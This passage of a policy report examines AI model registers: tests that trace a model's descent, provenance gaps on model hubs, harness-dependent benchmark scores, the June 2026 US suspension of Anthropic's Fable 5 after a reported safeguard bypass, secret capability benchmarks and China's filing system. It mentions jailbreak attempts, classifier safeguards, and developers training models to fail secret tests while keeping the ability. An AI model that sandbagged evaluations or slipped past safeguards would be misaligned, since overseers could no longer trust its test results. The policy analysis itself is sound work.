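*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared wrong answers, as teachers do to catch copying. It searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the source model reliably gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. The suspect model then answers those 40 with the options in different orders. In one illustration, a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the original's choice on 39 of the 40. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, as expected from guessing among four options.

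The benchmark in *Stemma* had 56 models and 770 pairs, of which 98 were related. With the threshold set so that 1% of unrelated pairs would falsely match, the paper's test found 87.8% of the related pairs. It found 93.5% in a separate experiment that varied the instructions and settings around the models. Nikolić and colleagues' test found only 19.4% on the main benchmark at the same false-match rate. Much of the gap was due to prompt format, since many source models received plain text while the suspect models received text formatted as a chat. When every model received plain text, the best earlier test found 81.6%, compared with 89.8% for the test in *Stemma*.

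If searchers ran the test, its detection rate would serve as the matching rate *m* in the earlier formula for an empty search. A false-match rate of 1% applies to each comparison, so the chance of at least one false match rises with the number of entries checked. If errors are independent, a tester who compared an unrelated model with every entry would have about an 18% chance of at least one false match in a register of 20 entries, and about 63% in a register of 100. An authority would therefore need a stricter threshold for searching the whole register than for checking a single claim. Zhang and colleagues warn against using a score as the only basis for enforcement.

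The 87.8% detection rate covers all the related models together, including fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled ones, so the rate for distilled models alone may differ. A distilled model probably repeats some of the original's mistakes, but if a company distils only the original's mathematical ability, the new model may share few of its mistakes about history or law.

All of these methods become less reliable when a seller deliberately tries to hide a model's origin.

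### Comparing the weights themselves

A tester with access to both sets of weights can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that developers start a network with random numbers, so it is arbitrary which of its thousands of internal units ends up with which function. Further training changes the units but generally leaves them in place, so unit 512 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 512 of its parent.

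The tester pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units have the same positions. If the models had separate random starts, the positions will match no better than chance. This gives an exact *p*-value, and the tester combines the results from all the layers.

Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models that shared the design of Meta's Llama 7B. They correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with *p*-values too small for a computer to store in the usual format. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount. This exceeds the one-third threshold at which the EU counts a modified model as new, so a model can be legally new and still easy to trace. A simple comparison of the models' outputs did not reliably separate the related pairs from the unrelated ones.

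To check for false alarms, the researchers trained two models on the same data with different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as independent. They also designed a second test for models whose structure has changed. Its output isn't guaranteed to be an exact *p*-value, but it behaved like one on 141 independent pairs. They used this test to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had built the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

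These tests classify a distilled model as independent by definition, because its training starts from its own randomly initialized weights. This is correct about the weights, but a buyer could mistake it for evidence that the model was developed without using a listed one.

The table applies these results to the six derivatives from the previous section. Its entries are inferred from tests on smaller models. Tests that used a model's answers to detect descent covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and tests that used weights covered models of up to 70 billion. The base model in the example has 2 trillion.

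| Derivative | Matches by hash? | Matches by answers? | Matches by weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackaged model | Yes, if the files are unchanged | Usually | Yes |
| Compressed copy | No | Usually | Probably |
| Fine-tune | No | Usually | Yes |
| Continuation | No | Less certain, since heavy retraining weakens the resemblance | Probably |
| Merge | No | Often | Probably |
| Distilled model | No | Uncertain | No |

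Compressed copies are therefore among the easier derivatives to trace technically, even though they escape nearly every legal duty. Distilled models are the hardest to trace.

### What model hubs record about parentage and licences

These tests would be unnecessary if everyone who uploaded a model recorded its origin. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. The tree for one version of IBM's Granite contains 147 models over five generations, and other trees are far larger.

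The trees come from tags on each model's page, such as one that names the model it was fine-tuned from. A missing tag can mean that someone trained the model from scratch or that the uploader didn't name the parent. To find out what share of derivatives have no recorded parent, a researcher would therefore have to investigate the untagged models one by one. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four annotators did this for a selection of models, consulting papers and code repositories where necessary. The paper also estimates that 7% of downloads go to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. A buyer of such a model would have to follow at least two correct tags to reach the original's entry, and one missing tag would stop the search.

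Other documentation is often missing or short too. Laufer and colleagues found that 67% of the models had a model card, while more than 600,000 had none. Half of the cards had fewer than about 240 words. Models derived from another model tended to have shorter cards than their parents, and their cards were more often generated automatically.

Uploaders attach information to each model, such as its tags, languages and licence. In a comparison of this information, two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Someone who used it to find a model's origin could easily mistake a sibling for the parent.

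Licences tend to change from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones. For example, models under Meta's Llama 3 licence tend to be ancestors of models under Apache 2.0. Laufer and colleagues note that the new terms sometimes differ from the parent model's, and suggest that a preference for open source may outweigh the pressure to comply with licences.

Some of these changes may be lawful, since a parent model's licence can allow derivatives to use a different one. But a fine-tuner generally can't cancel Meta's conditions by labelling a model "Apache 2.0". A company large enough to need Meta's permission might not find out if it trusted the label. This is worse than a missing licence, because a company that saw an empty field would at least know to look further.

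### The same model with two harnesses

Even a perfect match between a running model and its entry would not establish what the model can do, because the entry might report a test result obtained with a different harness. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model on the same day in September 2026. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal.

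The lower score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. In that harness, GPT-6 Astra selected which notes to carry from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

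ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels, but the gap remains when the effort is the same. The model did better on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning turned off than on the Standard one at maximum effort. It also usually cost less to run.

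OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its scores tripled when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed the conversation. A developer benefits from publishing the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

Scores from different harnesses are easy to confuse. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The first score came from the Provider Adapter harness and the second from the Standard one.

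ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous abilities, and scores on a cyberattack test might depend less on these two settings, or more. But if a government restricted every model that scored above 80% on such a test, and the scores varied with the harness as these do, the same weights would be restricted under one harness and unrestricted under the other. A customer could also take a model whose entry lists the lower score and connect it to a better harness, and neither a hash nor a test of descent would detect the change.

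### What a matchable entry would contain

An entry that outsiders could match to a running model would need at least the following:

- a hash of every released set of weights, with its version name and date, including compressed versions that the developer publishes itself;
- a way to test a service's answers, such as a set of questions with the model's usual replies, or a reference copy that an approved tester can query;
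- the test's threshold and its error rates, measured on fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models separately;
- links to the entries of every parent model, including any model whose outputs the developer used for distillation;
- the licence terms that continue to bind later users, with the date they took effect;
- test results for any restricted capability, each with the harness, reasoning effort and date.

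New York and California require transparency reports, but the reports do not have to include a hash, a behavioural test or a link to a parent model. A developer could easily supply most of these because it already has the information. The behavioural test takes more work, because someone has to keep a collection of unrelated models for comparison and remeasure the test's error rates as new models appear. That work seems better suited to an authority than to each developer.

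Hashes, parent links, licence terms and test conditions could be public. Only the authority or approved testers should have the questions for the behavioural test, because a seller who knew them could train a model to answer differently. A hospital could ask a tester to check its supplier's service and receive an answer such as "consistent with this entry, with a 1% chance of a false match if the models are unrelated". The tester would have to repeat the check from time to time, because a supplier can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service.

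A register would still rely mostly on the developer's word to link a distilled model to its source. An authority could ask for training records if it had the legal power, but a buyer with only the finished model could not confirm that the link was complete.

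## How capabilities are restricted, and who can find out

A test score in a register entry matters most when someone restricts access because of it. In 2025 and 2026, AI models were restricted in three ways in the United States. The government put model weights on its public list of export-controlled items, a developer released one model in versions with different safeguards, and the Commerce Department sent a private order to a single company. These methods differed greatly in how likely customers, rival developers and foreign researchers were to find out which restrictions applied to them before they acted.

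### A public list with technical parameters

The Commerce Control List covers goods, software and technology that may need a licence to be exported from the United States. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to maintain the list and require the licences. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system.

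Each entry has a code and often a technical parameter. Entry 3A090, for example, covers advanced computer chips and uses total processing performance, which depends on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An engineer can calculate this from a data sheet, look up the destination country and find out whether a sale needs a licence, without asking the government or the manufacturer.

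In January 2025, BIS (2025) added entry 4E091, for AI model weights, in a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry applied to closed models, those with unpublished weights, if their training took at least 10^26 operations. Weights produced abroad with controlled American hardware stayed on the list even after fine-tuning or compression. For compressed copies, this was stricter than the law in New York or the EU.

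A customer could not have used 4E091 the way an engineer uses 3A090, because developers often keep their training compute private. The entry also controlled only model weights. Ordinary customers send questions to a model over the internet and never receive its weights, so the entry would not have restricted them.

The entry's status is unclear. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Shortly before that date, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told his officials not to enforce it, and Commerce announced its rescission. But Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reports that BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

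*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both describe the rule as already rescinded, but in June 2026 the regulations still contained an entry for model weights. Someone who relied on these two careful legal commentaries would have thought there was no such entry, and that mistake could be expensive. Pillsbury, another law firm, advises exporters to assess their exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it.

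### One model in several versions

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, restricted one of them before any government required it to. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies under its Project Glasswing programme. On 9 June it released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its launch post that both were the same underlying model with different safeguards.

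Fable 5 was available to everyone. Smaller AI systems called classifiers checked each exchange, and if they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to distil the model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 was available only to Glasswing partners and had no such block on cybersecurity. Anthropic also planned a version for selected life scientists that removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber safeguards. Each of these is an access tier, a version of a service with its own safeguards and permitted users.

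Outsiders could learn a fair amount about these tiers. The launch post listed the restricted areas, and Fable notified users whenever Opus 4.8 answered in its place. A virologist could find out before subscribing that the older model would handle most biology questions. The post also reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch, but the rate for virologists could be much higher. If life scientists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of their sessions involved a switch, the overall figure could still be below 5%.

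The outcome of a borderline request was harder to predict. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless questions, and it can move the boundary at any time. A classifier it added later in June flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often than before. Someone who tested Fable on their own work on 10 June could have got a different result in July, even though the model had the same name.

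The developer also decides when a restriction ends. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release, but went ahead with one less than three months later. Anthropic said its safeguards had improved. It reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic disclosed more than the law requires, but it did not publish a standard for how strong the safeguards had to be, so a reader could not check its decision to release the model.

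### The order of 12 June

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to immediately suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

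Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in the time it had, so it turned off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a think tank, explains that this kind of control is poorly suited to cloud services because people sign up with an email address, without being asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location with commercial software.

Customers could first learn of the suspension from an error message. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute. He logged the first failure at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). He received a message that the model was not available and to use Opus 4.8.

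The government did not publish the letter. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent it, and Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. BIS has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government keeps these letters private and that they often come before broader public rules. Just Security considers the method familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

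The Commerce Department reversed its restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable. In return, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. Fable became available again on 1 July.

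### Two accounts of the reason

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, reported a way past one of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a serious weakness, that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort.

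Kessler defended the letter at a congressional hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing group, had done the evaluation. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would review an ordinary licence application, had not reviewed the letter, and said the rules did not require them to.

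Anthropic considered the finding minor. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Two weeks later, *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported more detailed tests. Three less capable models identified the same flaws as Fable, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

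The accounts differ on whether officials asked for a fix before they sent the letter. Anthropic's statement of 12 June doesn't mention such a request. The accounts also differ on how to measure the danger. Anthropic looked at what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and by that measure the risk was small if Anthropic's tests are right. But Anthropic had advertised the underlying model as the strongest in the world at cybersecurity. Only the safeguards kept the public from using that ability, so an official could reasonably treat a small hole in them as a warning about larger ones.

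There is little independent evidence to help decide between them. Anthropic tested its own product, and the government has not published its evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see how CAISI's work supported the order, unless the researchers reached that view only afterwards.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives a lawyer's case for the government, which is that officials who fear a leak of dangerous abilities should stop it first and argue about the technical merits later. This justifies acting within hours, but not keeping the letter private for the next eighteen days, when Anthropic had already publicly said what the letter required.

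### What people could have known

The table shows what three groups could have learned from public sources at each stage.

| Group | 11 June | 13 June | After Bloomberg published the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Which subjects Fable passed to an older model; nothing about nationality | That both models were off, and Anthropic's version of the reason | The wording of the order, but not how long it would last |
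| Rival developers | That BIS sent private letters about chips, and that federal review of new models was voluntary | That Commerce was willing to stop a model after its release | The legal provisions that Commerce cited, but not what level of ability would trigger another letter |
| Foreign researchers | That Fable was open to them | That the order barred them | That permanent residents of the United States did not count as foreign nationals |

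The last cell matters because Anthropic's statement referred only to "any foreign national". The letter used a definition from the export regulations that excludes lawful permanent residents, as Harvard Law Review explains. A German engineer in Boston with a green card could learn this only from a document the government had not released. The definition did not affect her own access to Fable, because Anthropic had turned the models off for everyone, but it would have mattered to an employer deciding which staff might lose access to the next restricted model.

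On 11 June, the Commerce Control List had no entry for access to a model that stays on its developer's servers, so its coverage of such restrictions was zero. With *c* = 0 in the formula for an empty search, searching the list would not have changed the chance that something was controlled.

A lawyer would probably have given the wrong answer too. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review argues that using Fable releases no technology in this sense, because the user sees answers but not the weights or source code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

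Commerce could reply that access amounts to a release because users could distil the model. Rozenshtein also suggests that a model's answer could itself count as technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. It also barred people from every country by relying on a regulation about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order.

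Some customers did not know they depended on the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows for anything that called Fable indirectly, including under another name. The hospital in Albany could have bought a triage service whose supplier had switched to Fable on 10 June. The hospital would have had no reason to read a statement about Fable, and its first sign of the suspension might have been a failed request or a change in the quality of the answers.

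Rivals learned that the government could restrict a model, but not what would lead it to do so. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Yet the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed but objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). To outsiders, this looked like an access tier that OpenAI had chosen itself, although the government had asked for it and approved the customers. A register would need to record who imposed a restriction as well as what it covers.

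The withdrawal of the controls left the status of later versions unclear. Commerce's letter named "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5". Anthropic has since replaced the public version with Fable 5.1 and then Fable 5.2, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2*. If the order had still been in force, customers would have had to guess whether it applied to a model that Anthropic had trained further and renamed. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June covered "the Mythos or Fable models", which may or may not include successors.

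### A benchmark that outsiders cannot read

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, three agencies (the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the standards institute NIST) are to build a classified set of tests of a model's abilities. The results determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

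Under this scheme, a developer can't work out for itself whether its model is covered, as it could with a compute threshold, because it doesn't have the questions or know the score that counts. It has to hand over the model to find out whether the model is in the category that it may hand over. Customers and foreign researchers learn the result only if the government or the developer announces it. Officials could also change the questions or the passing score, and nobody outside would notice that a model's classification had changed.

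Officials have good reasons to keep the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark secret. The tasks may reveal which weaknesses worry the government most, and a developer that knew them could train a model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. But neither reason requires officials to hide the general areas they test, the names of covered models already on sale, or the consequences of being covered.

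It is also doubtful that the process is fully voluntary. Despite the clause against mandatory licensing, Commerce required a licence for Fable under separate export powers. When a member of Congress asked what would make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government was close to a final version of the framework at the end of July. Hess listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether participation was truly voluntary among the points still unclear.

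Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more open arrangement in July. According to TechCentral, a South African technology site, his plan would have an industry-funded body under US government oversight test frontier models against a published protocol. Developers would take part voluntarily at first and might later have to pass the tests before selling a model in the United States. Critics replied that the government would keep its export powers and could still act outside the protocol.

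More testing would not have prevented the June dispute by itself. Anthropic says that it had already worked with the US government, the AI Security Institute and private firms to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. What the two sides lacked was an agreed rule for deciding how serious a newly discovered weakness has to be before someone withdraws a model. Anthropic has since proposed to score each one on four criteria:

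- how much ability it adds beyond widely available tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first of these. Sacks would presumably score it higher, but with a published scale he would have to explain why, and rival developers could see what the government considers serious.

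### Does publishing a restriction help people misuse a model?

The main reason to keep restricted capabilities off a public register is that the wrong people would read it. The full argument has four premises.

1. Some people want to use AI models to cause serious harm, and do not know which models or abilities would help them most.
2. A public entry would tell them something useful that they could not easily learn elsewhere.
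3. They could act on it, for example by getting into an account, stealing the weights or building a model that stays just under the threshold.
4. The extra harm would outweigh the benefit of notice to everyone else.

The first premise is plausible, and Anthropic designed its safeguards assuming that criminals would try hard to get round them. The second depends on what the entry contains. Anyone who read the launch post on 9 June knew that Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at cyberattack, who had access to it and what Anthropic would charge them. A criminal would have learned nothing new from an official entry with only the model's name and the word "cybersecurity". A criminal could have learned more from an entry that included the benchmark's questions, a score for each type of attack or a description of an unrepaired weakness.

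The third premise depends heavily on whether the model's weights are public. Knowing the name of a closed model does not get a criminal past its developer's account checks. But suppose someone fine-tunes an open model until it is very good at attacking power grids, then uploads it to a public hub where almost nobody notices it. A register entry with its name and hash would show readers exactly which file to download, and no authority could recall the copies. The argument for secrecy is strongest in cases like this, but so is an innocent user's need for a warning, because there may be no developer who would give one.

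Nobody seems to have measured the two sides of the fourth premise for AI models. In some other fields, the government has published anyway. For example, the US publishes a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, though a pathogen is harder to obtain than a file.

#### Publishing only the category

One response is to disclose that a restriction exists but withhold the technical details. An entry could give the model's name, the general area restricted, who may use it, who imposed the restriction, when it began and how to challenge it. Anthropic already publishes much of this for its own tiers.

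Commerce could have done the same on the evening of 12 June by announcing that access to two named models now required a licence, that permanent residents were exempt and that the reason was cybersecurity. It could have done so without describing how anyone had got past the safeguard. Just Security suggested that it also explain what Anthropic had to do to end the restriction and whether other models might be restricted too.

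Categories help customers more than developers. "Cybersecurity" is enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its supplier's model is under restriction. A developer will struggle to tell from that word whether next year's model will be restricted, just as an engineer reading a broad software patent struggles to tell whether a new product would infringe it.

For an obscure fine-tuned model, publishing even the name alone would reveal too much. An authority could instead keep the list private but let anyone submit the hash of a file they already have and learn whether it is listed. Services that check whether a password has leaked work similarly. A criminal could not use the answers to find the file, but a company that had downloaded it innocently would still get a warning. However, the check would detect only exact copies.

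#### Binding answers to individual enquiries

The other reply is to let people ask the regulator how the rules apply to them. BIS already classifies items for exporters who request it, and the US tax authority goes further. A taxpayer can describe a planned transaction and get a ruling, which the authority generally has to honour for that taxpayer if the description was accurate. The authority then publishes the ruling with the names removed, so other people can see how it applies the law, even though they can't rely on the ruling.

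A developer could submit a model to the office and ask whether it is covered and whether foreign customers may use it. The office would have to answer within a fixed time and could not penalise anyone who relied on the answer. The benchmark questions would stay secret. Customers could ask about a particular use of a particular model, which is often all they need to know.

The answer could hold until the office withdrew it in writing, with the withdrawal taking effect after a few days, or immediately in an emergency. Officials would not accept a permanently binding answer, because testers may discover a new weakness after release, as Amazon's researchers did. Under this rule, Anthropic would still have received its letter, but Commerce would have had to explain what had changed since its earlier answer.

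Repeated enquiries can also reveal the threshold. If a developer can make its model slightly weaker or stronger and ask again, each yes or no halves the threshold's possible range, and ten answers narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The office could limit this by checking who is asking, charging a fee and answering only a few times about closely related models. It would then need a way to decide which models are closely related, and a developer that wanted more answers would have an incentive to disguise the connection.

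## What AI registers in operation show about developers and researchers

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must already submit it to officials, who test it and add it to a public list if it passes. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed this process, according to *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. In 2024, Convergence Analysis described China's requirements as the earliest and most comprehensive of their kind.

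### Who files in China

China runs two overlapping registers. The older one, announced in 2021, covers algorithms that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, mainly those that decide what users see in apps such as TikTok. Providers have ten days from launch to report their name, the field in which they use the algorithm and a self-assessment. Later rules extended this duty to providers of software that generates text, images, sound and video.

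Generative products need a second filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain that a company makes the algorithm filing with the CAC itself and the generative AI filing with the CAC's provincial office. A recommendation feed with no generative part needs only the algorithm filing.

Neither duty depends on training compute. A small model must be listed if it runs a popular chatbot, but a company could train a very large one for its own staff without filing anything. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a university laboratory can train and study an unlisted model. The Chinese figures are therefore very weak evidence of what researchers use or avoid.

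Companies that build on someone else's model follow a lighter procedure. If an app only calls a model that has already been filed, its maker registers with the local office. The CAC publishes a separate total for these apps. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 330 such registrations in 2025, against 446 full filings.

### Getting through the review

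For a full filing, the company gives the provincial office a self-assessment, information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office examines the service and passes the file to the CAC. The pass marks come from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. At least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

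By the definitions used earlier, this is closer to a licence than to registration, because officials can turn a service down. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) offers some evidence that they do. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company's model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. This is a single anonymous account and is more than two years old.

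GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports a February 2026 press conference at which the city of Beijing attributed the faster process to one-on-one guidance for companies. The two-month average is the city's own figure and may leave out companies that gave up.

Nobody outside the CAC can calculate how often companies fail, because its notice for September and October 2026 gives the number of services that completed the process but not the number that applied, withdrew or were still waiting. The published figure would be 133 whether 140 services had applied or 600. With 140 applicants, the review would be close to a formality, while with 600 it would determine which products reach the public.

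### What the Chinese list shows an outsider

The public entries are short. In September the CAC announced three services that run on phones, and etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) names them as Honor's YOYO Claw, Xiaomi's miclaw and a product from StepFun. The full lists also give the province, the date and a filing number. The regulator keeps the self-assessment, the keywords and the test results private.

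The Chinese system does, however, give better notice of which model an app uses than anything in New York, California or the EU. A generative AI app already on the market must display its model's name and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on its product page. A hospital in Chengdu that bought a triage app for its patients could use the number to look up the model, while the hospital in Albany has to ask its supplier.

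The number is still reliable only if the seller is honest, and it does not identify a version. Only one listed service changed its entry in September and October 2026, although the list already had 1,112 services when September began. AI companies update their models far more often than that. Either the entries contain so little detail that most updates leave them accurate, or companies do not report the changes.

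The totals also need careful reading. Cui (2025) reports the earliest ones in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reports a total of 346 for the following spring, with DeepSeek among the services that had filed. For 2026, the CAC's two-monthly figures appear in two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* and the later *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. They also appear in two reports by the financial news outlet Yicai. *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives a cumulative total of 988 services as of 30 June, while *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) counts only the 124 services added in July and August.

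| Date | Services filed | Apps registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – | Cui |
| August 2024 | 188 | – | Cui |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 (by subtraction) | Cui, MLex |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | – | CGTN |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 (by addition) | 530 (by addition) | Digital Policy Alert |
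| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | Yicai |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | Yicai |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Every total since the end of 2024 equals the previous total plus the new filings. Adding the 446 filings of 2025 to 302 gives 748, and adding the 497 filings of 2026 gives 1,245. Some AI services in China very likely closed during those 22 months, so the CAC probably counts every service that ever completed the process, without subtracting those that closed. If so, 1,245 is the number of successful filings, and fewer services are available today.

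Regional figures are also hard to reconcile with the national ones. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reported over 200 filed models and 147 registered apps in January, and put the combined total at 35% of the national figure. Counting 200 models gives a combined total of 347, which is 29% of the CAC's 1,183 for the end of December. The actual number of models could be higher, but Beijing would have needed about 267 to reach 35%.

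### How much of the Chinese market is on the list

Estimating coverage requires knowing how many services should have filed. 魏 (2026), in *陸AI大模型突破1500個居全球第一 用戶逾6億人...普及率42.8％*, cites official data that China had more than 1,500 large models by early March. Dividing the 796 services on the February list by 1,500 would not measure compliance, because one model can power several services and many models are never released to the public.

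In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. The figure combines products that should have filed and didn't with products that broke other rules, such as those on illegal content. If a tenth of the 14,000, or 1,400, were unlisted products that had a duty to file or register, the 1,586 entries at the end of June would cover 53% of the products that should have been listed. If the share were one in a hundred, they would cover 92%.

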